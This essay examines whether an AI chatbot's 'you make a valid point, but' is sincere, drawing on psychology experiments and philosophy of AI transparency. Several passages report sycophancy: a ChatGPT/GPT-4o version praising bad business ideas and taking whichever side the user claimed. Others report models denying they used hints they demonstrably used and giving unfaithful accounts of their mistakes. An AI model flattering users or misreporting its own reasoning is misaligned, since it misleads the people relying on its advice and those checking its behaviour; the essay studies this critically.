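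But his advice to scrap the car depends on more than the state of the gearbox. He may be sticking to it because he gave it before he heard the price, because he just spent a bad morning on a similar car, or because he is annoyed that nobody thanked him for the last repair. People are poor at spotting influences like these, which come from the order of events, the surroundings or something that didn't happen. None of them sounds like a reason to scrap a car, so he would name the gearbox whether or not they affected him, and so would anyone else trying to explain his advice.

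He could be just as wrong about the price. He may believe it made him hesitate when it had no effect, like the readers who thought the messy crib had moved them. Or it may have made him much less sure, though he now thinks he had doubts from the start. He is sincere in all these cases, at least on accounts of sincerity that allow for honest mistakes about one's own mind.

The owner could learn more by asking him how sure he is both before and after mentioning the price, and writing down the first answer. Then it wouldn't matter if he later remembered having had the same doubts all along.

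## Why people read the same words differently when a machine writes them

Suppose the brother texts, "You make a valid point about the price, but the gearbox is going," and a chatbot writes the same sentence. The owner can picture the brother weighing the price against the gearbox and reaching a decision. It is harder to picture a chatbot doing this, so the owner may take its sentence for a stock phrase. Psychologists have studied why people feel they understand each other's reasoning, and how much their opinion of a text changes when they think a machine wrote it.

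### The judge and the algorithm

In 2013 an American named Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that the algorithm was a trade secret, so nobody could tell how it had reached that rating. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, point out that judges make the same kind of assessment every day without explaining it, and that this seems to worry people less. They suspected that people only think they understand how a judge decides.

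To test this, Bonezzi and colleagues had 400 people read about parole decisions, which depend on the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Some read that a judge assesses this risk, and others that an algorithm does. Half of each group then rated how well they understood the process, from 1 to 7. The other half gave their rating after explaining the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something. Earlier researchers had used this method to show that people overestimate their understanding of things like mechanical devices until they try to explain them. Bonezzi's team repeated the experiment with job interviews and medical scans.

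| Who or what decides | Understanding, rated straight away | Understanding, rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People first rated their understanding of the judge 1.39 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm, but after they tried to explain the process, the gap fell to 0.19. For recruiters it shrank less, to 0.80. Being unable to explain something doesn't prove that you don't understand it. A woman may know that her husband will hate a film without being able to say how she knows. But people were rating their own understanding, and those who had tried to explain the judge's reasoning rated theirs much lower.

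### Filling in the other person's reasoning

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to projection. People ask themselves how they would make a decision and assume that someone else makes it in much the same way. They do this more readily with a judge than with an algorithm, because a judge is more like them.

In one test of this idea, the researchers told some people that it is easy for an ordinary person to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. This raised or lowered people's confidence that they understood how they would do it themselves. Everyone then rated their understanding of how either a judge or an algorithm does it, tried to explain the process, and rated their understanding again. In the group told the task was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. In the group told it was difficult,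 they fell by 0.48 and 0.91, and the difference between the two was not significant. So people who doubted their own ability to do the task had much less of an illusion that they understood the judge, but about the same illusion that they understood the algorithm.

People's understanding of their own approach also correlated more strongly with their supposed understanding of the judge (0.76) than of the algorithm (0.48). The correlation for the algorithm is still far from zero, so people may project onto machines too, though less than onto judges.

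In the other test, which concerned similarity, some people described how they differed from a radiologist or a scan-reading algorithm before rating how well they understood that radiologist or algorithm. The exercise lowered the average first rating for the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25. The algorithm's average was 3.23 without the exercise and 3.51 with it. People who had done the exercise therefore did not claim to understand the radiologist better than the algorithm.

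Projection would help explain why the brother's text seems more meaningful than the chatbot's. The owner knows how it feels to see the appeal of a cheap repair and still worry about the gearbox, and assumes that the brother felt the same, though his sentence is too short to show whether he did.

However, these experiments concerned algorithms that make decisions, not conversational models. Unlike a risk score, a chatbot writes "I" and gives reasons in ordinary English, which may lead people to project more. Participants also had no information about how the judge or the algorithm worked, and Bonezzi and colleagues think an explanation could weaken or strengthen the illusion. Projection can also reduce trust in people. Someone who is tempted to hire applicants of their own sex may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so trust the algorithm more.

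### One's own "yes, but" and other people's

People are not always so generous to each other, and some have called the concession a debating trick. The review *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) describes how readily people see bias in others while denying it in themselves. For example, doctors accept that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors but think they themselves resist that influence.

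Pronin's main explanation is that people use different evidence to judge their own bias than to judge other people's. They search their own thoughts for a bad motive and usually don't find one, because most biases work outside awareness, but they judge others by what they do. In an experiment reported in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007), people rated either their own susceptibility to various biases or other people's, then described how they had made their ratings. Those rating themselves relied more on looking for thoughts and motives, while those rating others relied more on how people generally behave.

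This could explain why a speaker and a listener disagree about the same "yes, but". Suppose a manager wants to move the office, hears a colleague object to the rent, and says, "Good point, but I still think we should move." She remembers thinking about the rent, so the concession feels honest to her. He sees that she wanted to move before he spoke and still does, so it looks to him like a courtesy. Reading her thoughts might not change his mind much. Pronin reports that people think others are more biased than themselves even when they have detailed access to the others' thoughts.

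Disagreement makes this worse. People tend to assume that they see things as they are, so they suspect that anyone who reaches a different conclusion from the same facts is biased. American students asked about possible responses to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 saw more bias in fellow students whose views were further from their own. "Valid point, but" nearly always comes from someone who still disagrees, so the listener has a reason to be suspicious as soon as they hear the "but".

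The explanation from introspection is less secure than the asymmetry itself. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested 1,057 people on 18 biases and found strong evidence that people think themselves less biased than others. But the evidence best supported a different explanation, that the wording of the experiments produces the effect. Participants first read that people in general show some bias, then rate themselves and the average person. They rate the average person as biased because they have just read it, but nothing they have read implies that they are biased too. Pronin can answer that the effect disappears when people learn how unreliable introspection is. But people who learn this also learn that they are probably biased themselves, so the result doesn't clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

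If Pronin is right about introspection and Bonezzi and colleagues are right about projection, the chatbot is at a double disadvantage. A listener judges the brother by his behaviour but also imagines that he weighed the point to some extent. The listener judges the chatbot by its behaviour too, perhaps with some idea of how such programs work, but is less inclined to imagine that it weighed anything. The difference should be smaller when the human speaker seems very unlike the listener. A voter who hears a politician from the other party say "my opponent makes a valid point, but" may project onto her about as little as onto a machine.

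### Changing only the label

Researchers can measure how much authorship matters by showing people the same text and changing only the stated author. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, but rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments here, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either AI or a person. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the label said a person had written them. Participants who suspected, without prompting, that the supposed person had used AI also rated the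 reply lower. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised caring about the participant or sharing their feelings.

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found a much weaker effect with relationship advice. They used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, and shuffled the labels so that many were false. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no significant difference. But they had to exclude nearly a third of the original participants for failing a question about their instructions, which included the label. In the second, with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page next to a picture of a person or a robot. Advice with the human label now scored 0.31 points higher for quality on a five-point scale, and 0.33 points higher for seeming to share the reader's feelings. These effects are small, at 0.26 and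 0.21 standard deviations.

The content of the advice mattered more than the label. In the second experiment, GPT-4's texts scored 0.59 points higher for quality than the human ones, whatever the label. The researchers had chosen the texts that earlier readers found most human, so a label might matter more on text that sounds machine-written. They also set a strict threshold for statistical significance, so they may have dismissed some real effects. In the first experiment, texts labeled as human scored higher on average than texts labeled as AI for every quality they measured.

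In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), 801 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which most outsiders would have blamed them. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written theirs. The human label raised ratings of the reply's quality by 0.64 points and trust in the writer's integrity by 1.09 points. But it made no significant difference to how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

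A study of policy arguments had a similar result. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but some were labelled as the work of an expert AI model, some as the work of a human policy expert, and some had no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100.

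| Text | What the researchers measured | Advantage of the human label over the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice, second experiment | Quality, out of 5 | 0.31 |
| Relationship advice, second experiment | Sharing the reader's feelings, out of 5 | 0.33 |
| Replies about a quarrel | Quality of the reply | 0.64 |
| Replies about a quarrel | Trust in the writer's integrity | 1.09 |
| Replies about a quarrel | Belief that one was in the right | Not significant |
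| Arguments about policy | Change in support, out of 100 | 1.04, not significant |

The experiment on policy can't rule out a small effect, since the range of plausible values runs from a 2.89-point advantage for the human label to a 0.80-point advantage for the AI label. The word "expert" may also have helped the AI. But older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. The evidence conflicts on whether labels affect belief in a text's accuracy. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant difference, while Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects.

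None of these experiments was designed to test an apology or a concession, but they suggest how people would react to one. "You make a valid point" tells the user that the writer has taken them seriously, and people discount that kind of message when they think AI wrote it. "The gearbox may not last another year" is an argument, and an AI label seems to have little effect on how convincing people find an argument. So a user who learns that a chatbot wrote both would probably think less of the first but find the second about as convincing as before.

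### Friendliness, agreement and authenticity

The way a chatbot writes also affects whether people believe it is being genuine. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people discussed driverless cars with a version of GPT-4o. Half got a version that praised them with phrases like "That's an excellent point!", and half got a neutral one. Within each half, the model adopted some people's opinions and kept giving the others both sides. People then rated its authenticity out of 7, based on how artificial or insincere it seemed and whether they thought it was pretending to please them.

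| The model's manner | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the complimentary model seem less authentic but the neutral model seem more authentic. Many of the people who got both praise and agreement were sceptical, and one compared the model to a "yes man". People who got agreement without praise could take it as a sign that their arguments were good. Sun and Wang had instructed the model to agree, but one of these people thought its programming wasn't the reason it agreed, and explained, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars."

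Praise from a model that keeps giving both sides is the combination closest to "you make a valid point, but", and it scored 4.03. This suggests that the "but" can help the praise, because a model that only flattered users would have stopped at the compliment. One participant liked that the model "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". This reaction is nearly the reverse of the suspicion people have of human opponents, although the model was never really an opponent, since it gave both sides whatever the user thought.

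The pattern is modest and only just statistically significant, and it comes from conversations about a single topic that few people feel strongly about. The manipulation of tone was also weak. People's ratings of how complimentary the model was averaged 4.97 for one version and 4.81 for the other.

### How users catch flattery

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has much more evidence for judging its replies than a study participant who reads only one. For *AI Sycophancy*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, and closely analysed those about flattery.

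Many users had noticed the stock praise at the start of replies, and one had mostly stopped reading the first paragraph. Others tested it. A start-up founder deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Another user described an angry outburst as its target, and ChatGPT agreed that the other person had lashed out. The user then claimed to be that other person and to have been perfectly calm, and ChatGPT praised their composure. Users also sent the same proposal to a rival model, or asked the same question with a different slant to see whether the answer changed to match.

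These users judge the chatbot by its behaviour, which is how Pronin thinks people judge each other. They do it well because they can vary what they say and see how it responds. One user complained that ChatGPT told them they were right whenever they objected. They knew they weren't always right, so they felt they couldn't trust its judgement.

Some users still value the flattery. People coping with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem said it gave them support they lacked elsewhere, and one credited ChatGPT with helping them recognise domestic abuse. Noshin and colleagues estimate from counts of emotional words that favourable and unfavourable discussions of flattery were about equally common, at roughly 10% each. Word counts are a crude measure, and people who post about flattery have presumably noticed it more than most users have.

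### Why people also trust too much

Users seem much less suspicious in the experiments in *Science*. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the attraction of flattery because the other chatbot was disapproving rather than neutral. The researchers left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

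This seems to contradict Sun and Wang, whose participants distrusted a model that praised and agreed with them. Tone may explain part of the difference. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the replies. People trusted the chatbot's integrity more when it took their side, but a warm, human-like style reduced this effect, though the reduction was only just significant. The style made no difference to how right people felt. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives an example of flattery in a flat tone. A user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model answered, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The word "unconventional" is a small concession to the girlfriend's side, but she isn't in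 the conversation to dispute it.

Participants rated the flattering and the critical chatbots as equally objective. Those who thought their adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its approval, although they may have called it objective because it had convinced them. Cody Turner, an ethicist quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, thinks people subconsciously regard computers as more objective than humans. If he is right, a chatbot's sympathy seems hollow because nobody in particular is giving it, and its verdict could seem impartial for the same reason.

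Whether people trust a reply too much or too little seems to depend largely on whether they agree with its conclusion. People think that those who disagree with them are biased, so they have little reason to look for a motive in a reply that reaches their own conclusion. Trust also depends on what they are judging, since people who doubt that a machine cares about them may still accept its arguments. A habit of flattery is hard to see in one reply but becomes obvious over many, especially to someone who tests for it.

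Suppose the owner of the twelve-year-old car wants to keep it. One chatbot writes, "The repair is far cheaper, so keeping the car is a reasonable decision." Another writes, "That's an excellent point about the price! But I would still replace it." The owner will probably find the first fair-minded and the second scripted, though the first may have agreed only because the owner wanted it to. Knowing that a machine wrote the reply may not help much. In the experiment with labels, people who thought they were reading AI trusted the writer less, but its approval left them about as sure that they were right as people who thought they were reading a person's reply.

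## Whether a stricter standard for AI is justified

The owner of the twelve-year-old car might accept "valid point, but" from the brother and want proof that it is sincere from a chatbot. Demanding more of an AI system's explanations than of a person's in the same role is a double standard, and philosophers and lawyers have argued for years about whether it is fair. Most had in mind software that helps to decide on bail, loans or job applications, so only some of their arguments apply to a conversation about a gearbox.

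### The case for a single standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold algorithms to "an unrealistically high standard" because they overestimate how transparent people are. They criticize a 2018 report in which a committee of Britain's House of Lords thought it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Judges couldn't meet that demand either. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until one seems to support it. And although judges can say how much weight they gave each factor in sentencing, they can't say how their brains arrived at those weights.

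Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to describe the explanations people do offer. We can explain behaviour by physics, by design (how the parts work together), or by beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, we say that she overspent last week and is saving for a home. A list of her brain states would not help someone who wanted to know why she stayed in.

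Explanations of this kind are enough to justify what people do, so Zerilli and colleagues conclude that similar ones should be enough for algorithms. For example, a driver might learn from an insurer's software that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night, and a human underwriter would hardly give him a fuller explanation.

They still want strict standards for parole decisions and looser ones for film recommendations, but they think the stakes should set the standard, whether a person or an AI decides. If AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, however, they think a stricter standard for it would probably be justified.

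### Two situations that call for more

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2021. They start from a premise Zerilli and colleagues accept, that important decisions should be as transparent as feasible at a reasonable cost. If an algorithm can feasibly be made more transparent than a person, there is already some reason to do so.

Their first argument is that some failures can be explained only by a system's design. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after its automatic stability system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. Investigators needed to know that the system relied heavily on a single sensor and that the sensor had failed, and this explanation leaves out both facts.

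One objection is that human behaviour sometimes needs a design explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we cite the disorder, not the person's reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh agree, but answer that we can usually inspect an algorithm's design much better than a brain's. We also choose the design, so we are more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person does.

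Their second argument concerns systems to which we can't attribute reasons. Suppose a program recognises dogs in pictures by multiplying and dividing the colour values of several pixels. The result may predict very well whether a picture shows a dog, but it doesn't correspond to any belief about dogs, such as that they have four legs. Other software can produce a readable approximation, but nobody can check that it matches what the program uses. Until better methods exist, we can explain only the program's design.

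The first argument applies easily to chatbots. If a user had asked the flattering version of GPT-4o why it praised a bad idea, it would probably have listed the idea's merits, but the useful explanation was how OpenAI had trained it. The second argument is weaker here, because a chatbot at least gives its reasons in words. But Dennett holds that attributing a belief to a system makes sense only if doing so helps predict what the system does. If a chatbot states that price matters but gives the same advice at every price, its statement is not enough to justify attributing that belief to it.

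The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In later work, Zerilli still holds that an explanation in terms of reasons will often be enough if it tracks the system's behaviour, but also considers cases that require a deeper explanation.

### Whether what is good enough for people is good enough for AI

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the case for a single standard as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. He rejects the second. He argues that although people hide a lot, what they hide is stable, similar from one person to the next, and fairly safe. A human official may give false reasons for a decision, but no hidden process in the official's brain will lead to a plan to turn the universe into paper clips. Some theorists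 fear that an AI system could arrive at such a plan, and its ability to give plausible reasons would help disguise it.

Hill's more ordinary example is racism. He argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an algorithm may find new ways to be racist and to hide it. He doesn't consider his stricter standard a double standard, because he also wouldn't entrust decisions to new kinds of humans if they developed as quickly and in as many different ways as AI does.

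A user asking about a car has less to fear, but part of the argument still applies. A car owner knows what usually skews a brother's advice, such as pride or a bad morning at work, and can allow for it, but few users would guess that a tag in a question's metadata could change a chatbot's answer.

Hill may exaggerate the contrast. People vary greatly in how well they know their own reasons, and models from five companies all took much the same position in essays about cleanliness. His stronger point is that AI changes quickly, so what users learn about one model's habits may not be true of the version that replaces it.

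### What the person affected is owed

Some arguments for transparency concern respect more than accuracy. A loan officer who tosses a coin may reach the right answer, but still fails to give the applicant the consideration owed to people affected by a decision. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) distinguishes such procedural arguments from those about outcomes. It concludes that AI can support human decision-makers, even in high-risk decisions, but should not largely replace them and leave them only to check its outputs.

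This need not lead to a double standard. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque decision can threaten the autonomy of the person affected whether a human or a machine makes it. A loan applicant is owed an explanation whether the bank's officer decides by flipping a coin or the bank uses software to decide.

In a conversation, the model usually doesn't decide anything, since the user is free to keep the car. But when the model says "you make a valid point", it tells the user that it has considered the objection. If it hasn't, it misleads the user about whether they received the consideration that people are owed under the procedural argument.

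### Training that rewards pleasing text

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, counted AI's freedom from social pressure as a strength. Zerilli and colleagues likewise argued that machines don't need the threat of dismissal or disgrace, because nobody can give them an incentive to behave badly. This was reasonable for software that scores loan applications, but it is much less convincing for a chatbot whose developer has rewarded it for replies that people liked.

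Such training may also produce apologies that sound more insightful than they are. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models explained their mistakes on the title question after learning the right answer. They blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions, but the model that described the bias most fluently also showed it most strongly.

One counterargument is that people also learn to please. Parents praise children for being gracious, sales staff earn commission, and the writers in the receptiveness experiments sounded more open because they were told to. Most customers discount "you make a valid point" when a car dealer says it. Someone who discounts a chatbot's concession for the same reason applies one standard to both.

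How much to discount an AI system's "you make a valid point" depends on how the system was trained. Its developer may have rewarded empty praise or penalised it, and users can't tell which just from knowing that a machine wrote the sentence.

### One model and millions of listeners

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) deliberately sets standards of honesty for Claude that are "substantially higher" than those in many ordinary views of human ethics. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in later ones. Claude could also influence society far more than one person could if it nudged people towards its own views.

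Zerilli and colleagues respond to arguments from scale by pointing out that some human decisions also affect many people. A supreme court's rulings bind every citizen, and some politicians can send an army to war. Such decisions call for a high standard because the stakes are high, and so do a machine's decisions when their stakes are high.

That answer works for judges and presidents, but users mostly compare a chatbot with a brother or a family doctor. If the brother gives empty praise in one conversation in a hundred, few people will hear it. A model with the same habit would give empty praise 100,000 times in ten million conversations. A second opinion from another company's app may not help, because that app may run on the same model.

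The number of conversations an AI system has doesn't change how likely any one of its replies is to be sincere. If a person and an AI system each give empty praise in one of every hundred conversations, a user has a 1% chance of getting it from either. Scale is therefore a good reason for developers to test a model thoroughly before millions of people use it, but it gives a user no extra reason to distrust a particular reply.

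### No shared biology

A listener who usually says "valid point" after feeling the force of an objection can infer that her brother probably does too, because his brain is much like hers. She can't make the same inference about a language model. It learned the phrase from people who may have felt that force, but the example of 36 + 59 showed that a model can learn how people describe a process while using a different process itself.

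*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) discusses software that explains other software's decisions. It argues that to explain a decision by someone's reasons, we have to assume that they have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Users who assume this about an opaque system may come to rely on it too much.

But shared biology only makes it likely that the brother can weigh an objection, not that he weighed this one. People with ordinary brains have sincerely defended choices they never made, and Bonezzi's experiments suggest that we overestimate how well we understand other people's decisions. The listener has less evidence to go on with a model, but this doesn't show that the model weighed nothing.

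### No reputation to lose

If the brother says that cost matters and then recommends a £14,000 car, people will point out the inconsistency. Some philosophers think this pressure makes human explanations more reliable than they look. On their view, which they call "mindshaping", giving a reason commits the speaker to acting on it, so even an invented reason can later become a real one.

There is some evidence that people's false explanations of their past choices can still help predict what they will do next. In a follow-up to the choice-blindness experiments, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen later chose it when they saw the pair again. In another study, people who had unknowingly accepted a reversal of their political opinion often still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

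Philosophers have contrasted this with programs that write explanations for a separate decision system and can't affect what that system does. In a chatbot, the same model gives the reason and the later advice, so saying "cost matters" could influence which car it recommends two messages later. But a new conversation normally starts without that commitment.

As Butlin and Viebahn point out, there is also little sign that losing credibility would harm the model itself. It can harm the company, however. Williams and Bayne discuss a proposal by the philosopher Philip Nickel that ultimate responsibility for what machines say lies with people or companies, or with nobody at all. The last possibility would worry a user who has scrapped a good car, but laws or contracts could rule it out by making a company answerable.

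A speaker with no reputation at stake can still be sincere. Williams and Bayne note that losing credibility isn't bad for a young child in any robust sense. A parent may check whether a three-year-old has brushed her teeth without assuming that she is lying.

### A speaker that can be tested again

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended holding AI, for now, to a similar standard of explanation as people. They also noted that some questions are easier to answer about AI. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, a bank can change the applicant's race, keep everything else the same and run the software again. It can't do this with a loan officer, who will remember the first application.

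It is reasonable to ask for a good test when it is easy to run. People may also have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive tests, which a chatbot probably lacks. These are sound reasons to examine models more strictly, but they don't show that people would pass the same tests. A model that fails has done worse than the tester hoped, but not necessarily worse than a person who was never tested.

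*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) proposes conditions that a model's report about its inner states must meet before it counts as evidence. These rest partly on the idea that a speaker with access to such a state will reject a false assumption about it. A user could test this by asking a model, "Why did my brother's opinion change your advice?" when it had given the same advice before hearing about him. If the model explains how the brother persuaded it, its report is worth little as evidence. Yet many people in the choice-blindness experiments also accepted a false assumption, giving reasons for choices they had not made.

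A fair comparison should give people and machines the same test. Zerilli has suggested that explanations of a machine's decisions should predict its behaviour at least as accurately as people's explanations predict theirs. For example, a researcher could ask mechanics and models what they would advise at various brake prices, then give both similar cases some weeks later and compare their advice with their predictions. If the models predicted their own advice as accurately as the mechanics predicted theirs, it would be hard to justify trusting only the mechanics' accounts of how price affects their advice.

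### Asking for proof and presuming insincerity

Someone who applies a stricter standard of proof wants more evidence before believing that the model weighed the objection, while someone who presumes insincerity already believes that it didn't. They may both ask for proof when the model says "valid point", but they respond differently to that proof.

Suppose models that take price into account pass a certain test nine times as often as models that don't. If a model passes, a listener who started at even odds should now put the odds that it takes price into account at 9 to 1, or 90%. This listener might have needed only 70% confidence to believe the brother but require 90% to believe a machine, and the model has now met that stricter standard. A listener who presumed insincerity might have started at 10%, and the same result would bring this listener only to 50%.

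They also differ when there is no test. The first listener doesn't know whether the point counted and can still use the advice about the gearbox, while the second thinks the model is pretending and may therefore reject good advice.

A low initial estimate of a speaker's sincerity can be fair if the listener has evidence for it. The version of GPT-4o that praised users' insight in nearly every conversation about feminism had made its praise worthless, as has a manager who says "good point" but never acts on it. Someone who starts at 10% only because the speaker is a machine has no such evidence.

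### A doctor and a model

Suppose a patient taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, tells his doctor that his legs have ached since he started it and that he would like to stop. She answers, "You make a valid point about the aches, but your risk of a heart attack is high, so I would keep taking a statin." Later he asks a language model, which answers in the same words.

The patient may fairly ask both the doctor and the model why the risk outweighs the aches. Both answers should cover how large the risk is, how much the drug reduces it, and whether a lower dose or another statin might help. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) distinguishes normative reasons, which justify a decision, from motivating reasons, which explain why someone made it. The paper argues that a model can be trustworthy if its decisions are justifiable, even when nobody can explain them.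 The patient can check either justification against medical guidance without knowing how the doctor or the model reached the decision, so he doesn't need two standards here.

But "valid point" also implies that the aches made some difference. He can ask each of them what would change the advice. An answer such as "a blood test that showed muscle damage" gives him something to do next, whatever produced it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defends models' explanations on similar grounds, arguing that they can be highly useful for action even when their faithfulness is questionable.

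If he wants evidence that the aches counted, he can instead ask to see the doctor's notes, which should mention the aches, and ask whether a drug company pays her. She may also have to explain her reasoning to a colleague. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that newly qualified doctors routinely do this, while experienced ones don't, because their time is worth more and they make fewer mistakes. He can't reasonably demand proof that nothing else, such as a patient she saw that morning, influenced her, since she may not know.

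The model lacks a doctor's years of practice, and testing it takes up no doctor's time. The patient can therefore expect whoever offers it for medical advice to have tested it on many similar cases, with no aches, mild aches and severe ones, and to publish how often the advice changed. The tests should also vary details that shouldn't affect the advice, such as whether the patient sounds annoyed. The patient shouldn't have to run these tests himself, and the model's assurance that it considered his aches can't replace them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models have denied noticing hints they demonstrably used.

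He can also ask who is responsible if the advice harms him. The doctor can lose her licence, but since the model has no licence, a company or clinic has to accept responsibility for its advice. If none will, he has a good reason to act only on the doctor's advice.

He doesn't need to start by assuming that the model didn't mean it. If the tests show that it recommends the tablets just as firmly to people who can barely walk, he can conclude that the aches didn't affect its recommendation. He could conclude the same about the doctor if her records showed the same pattern.
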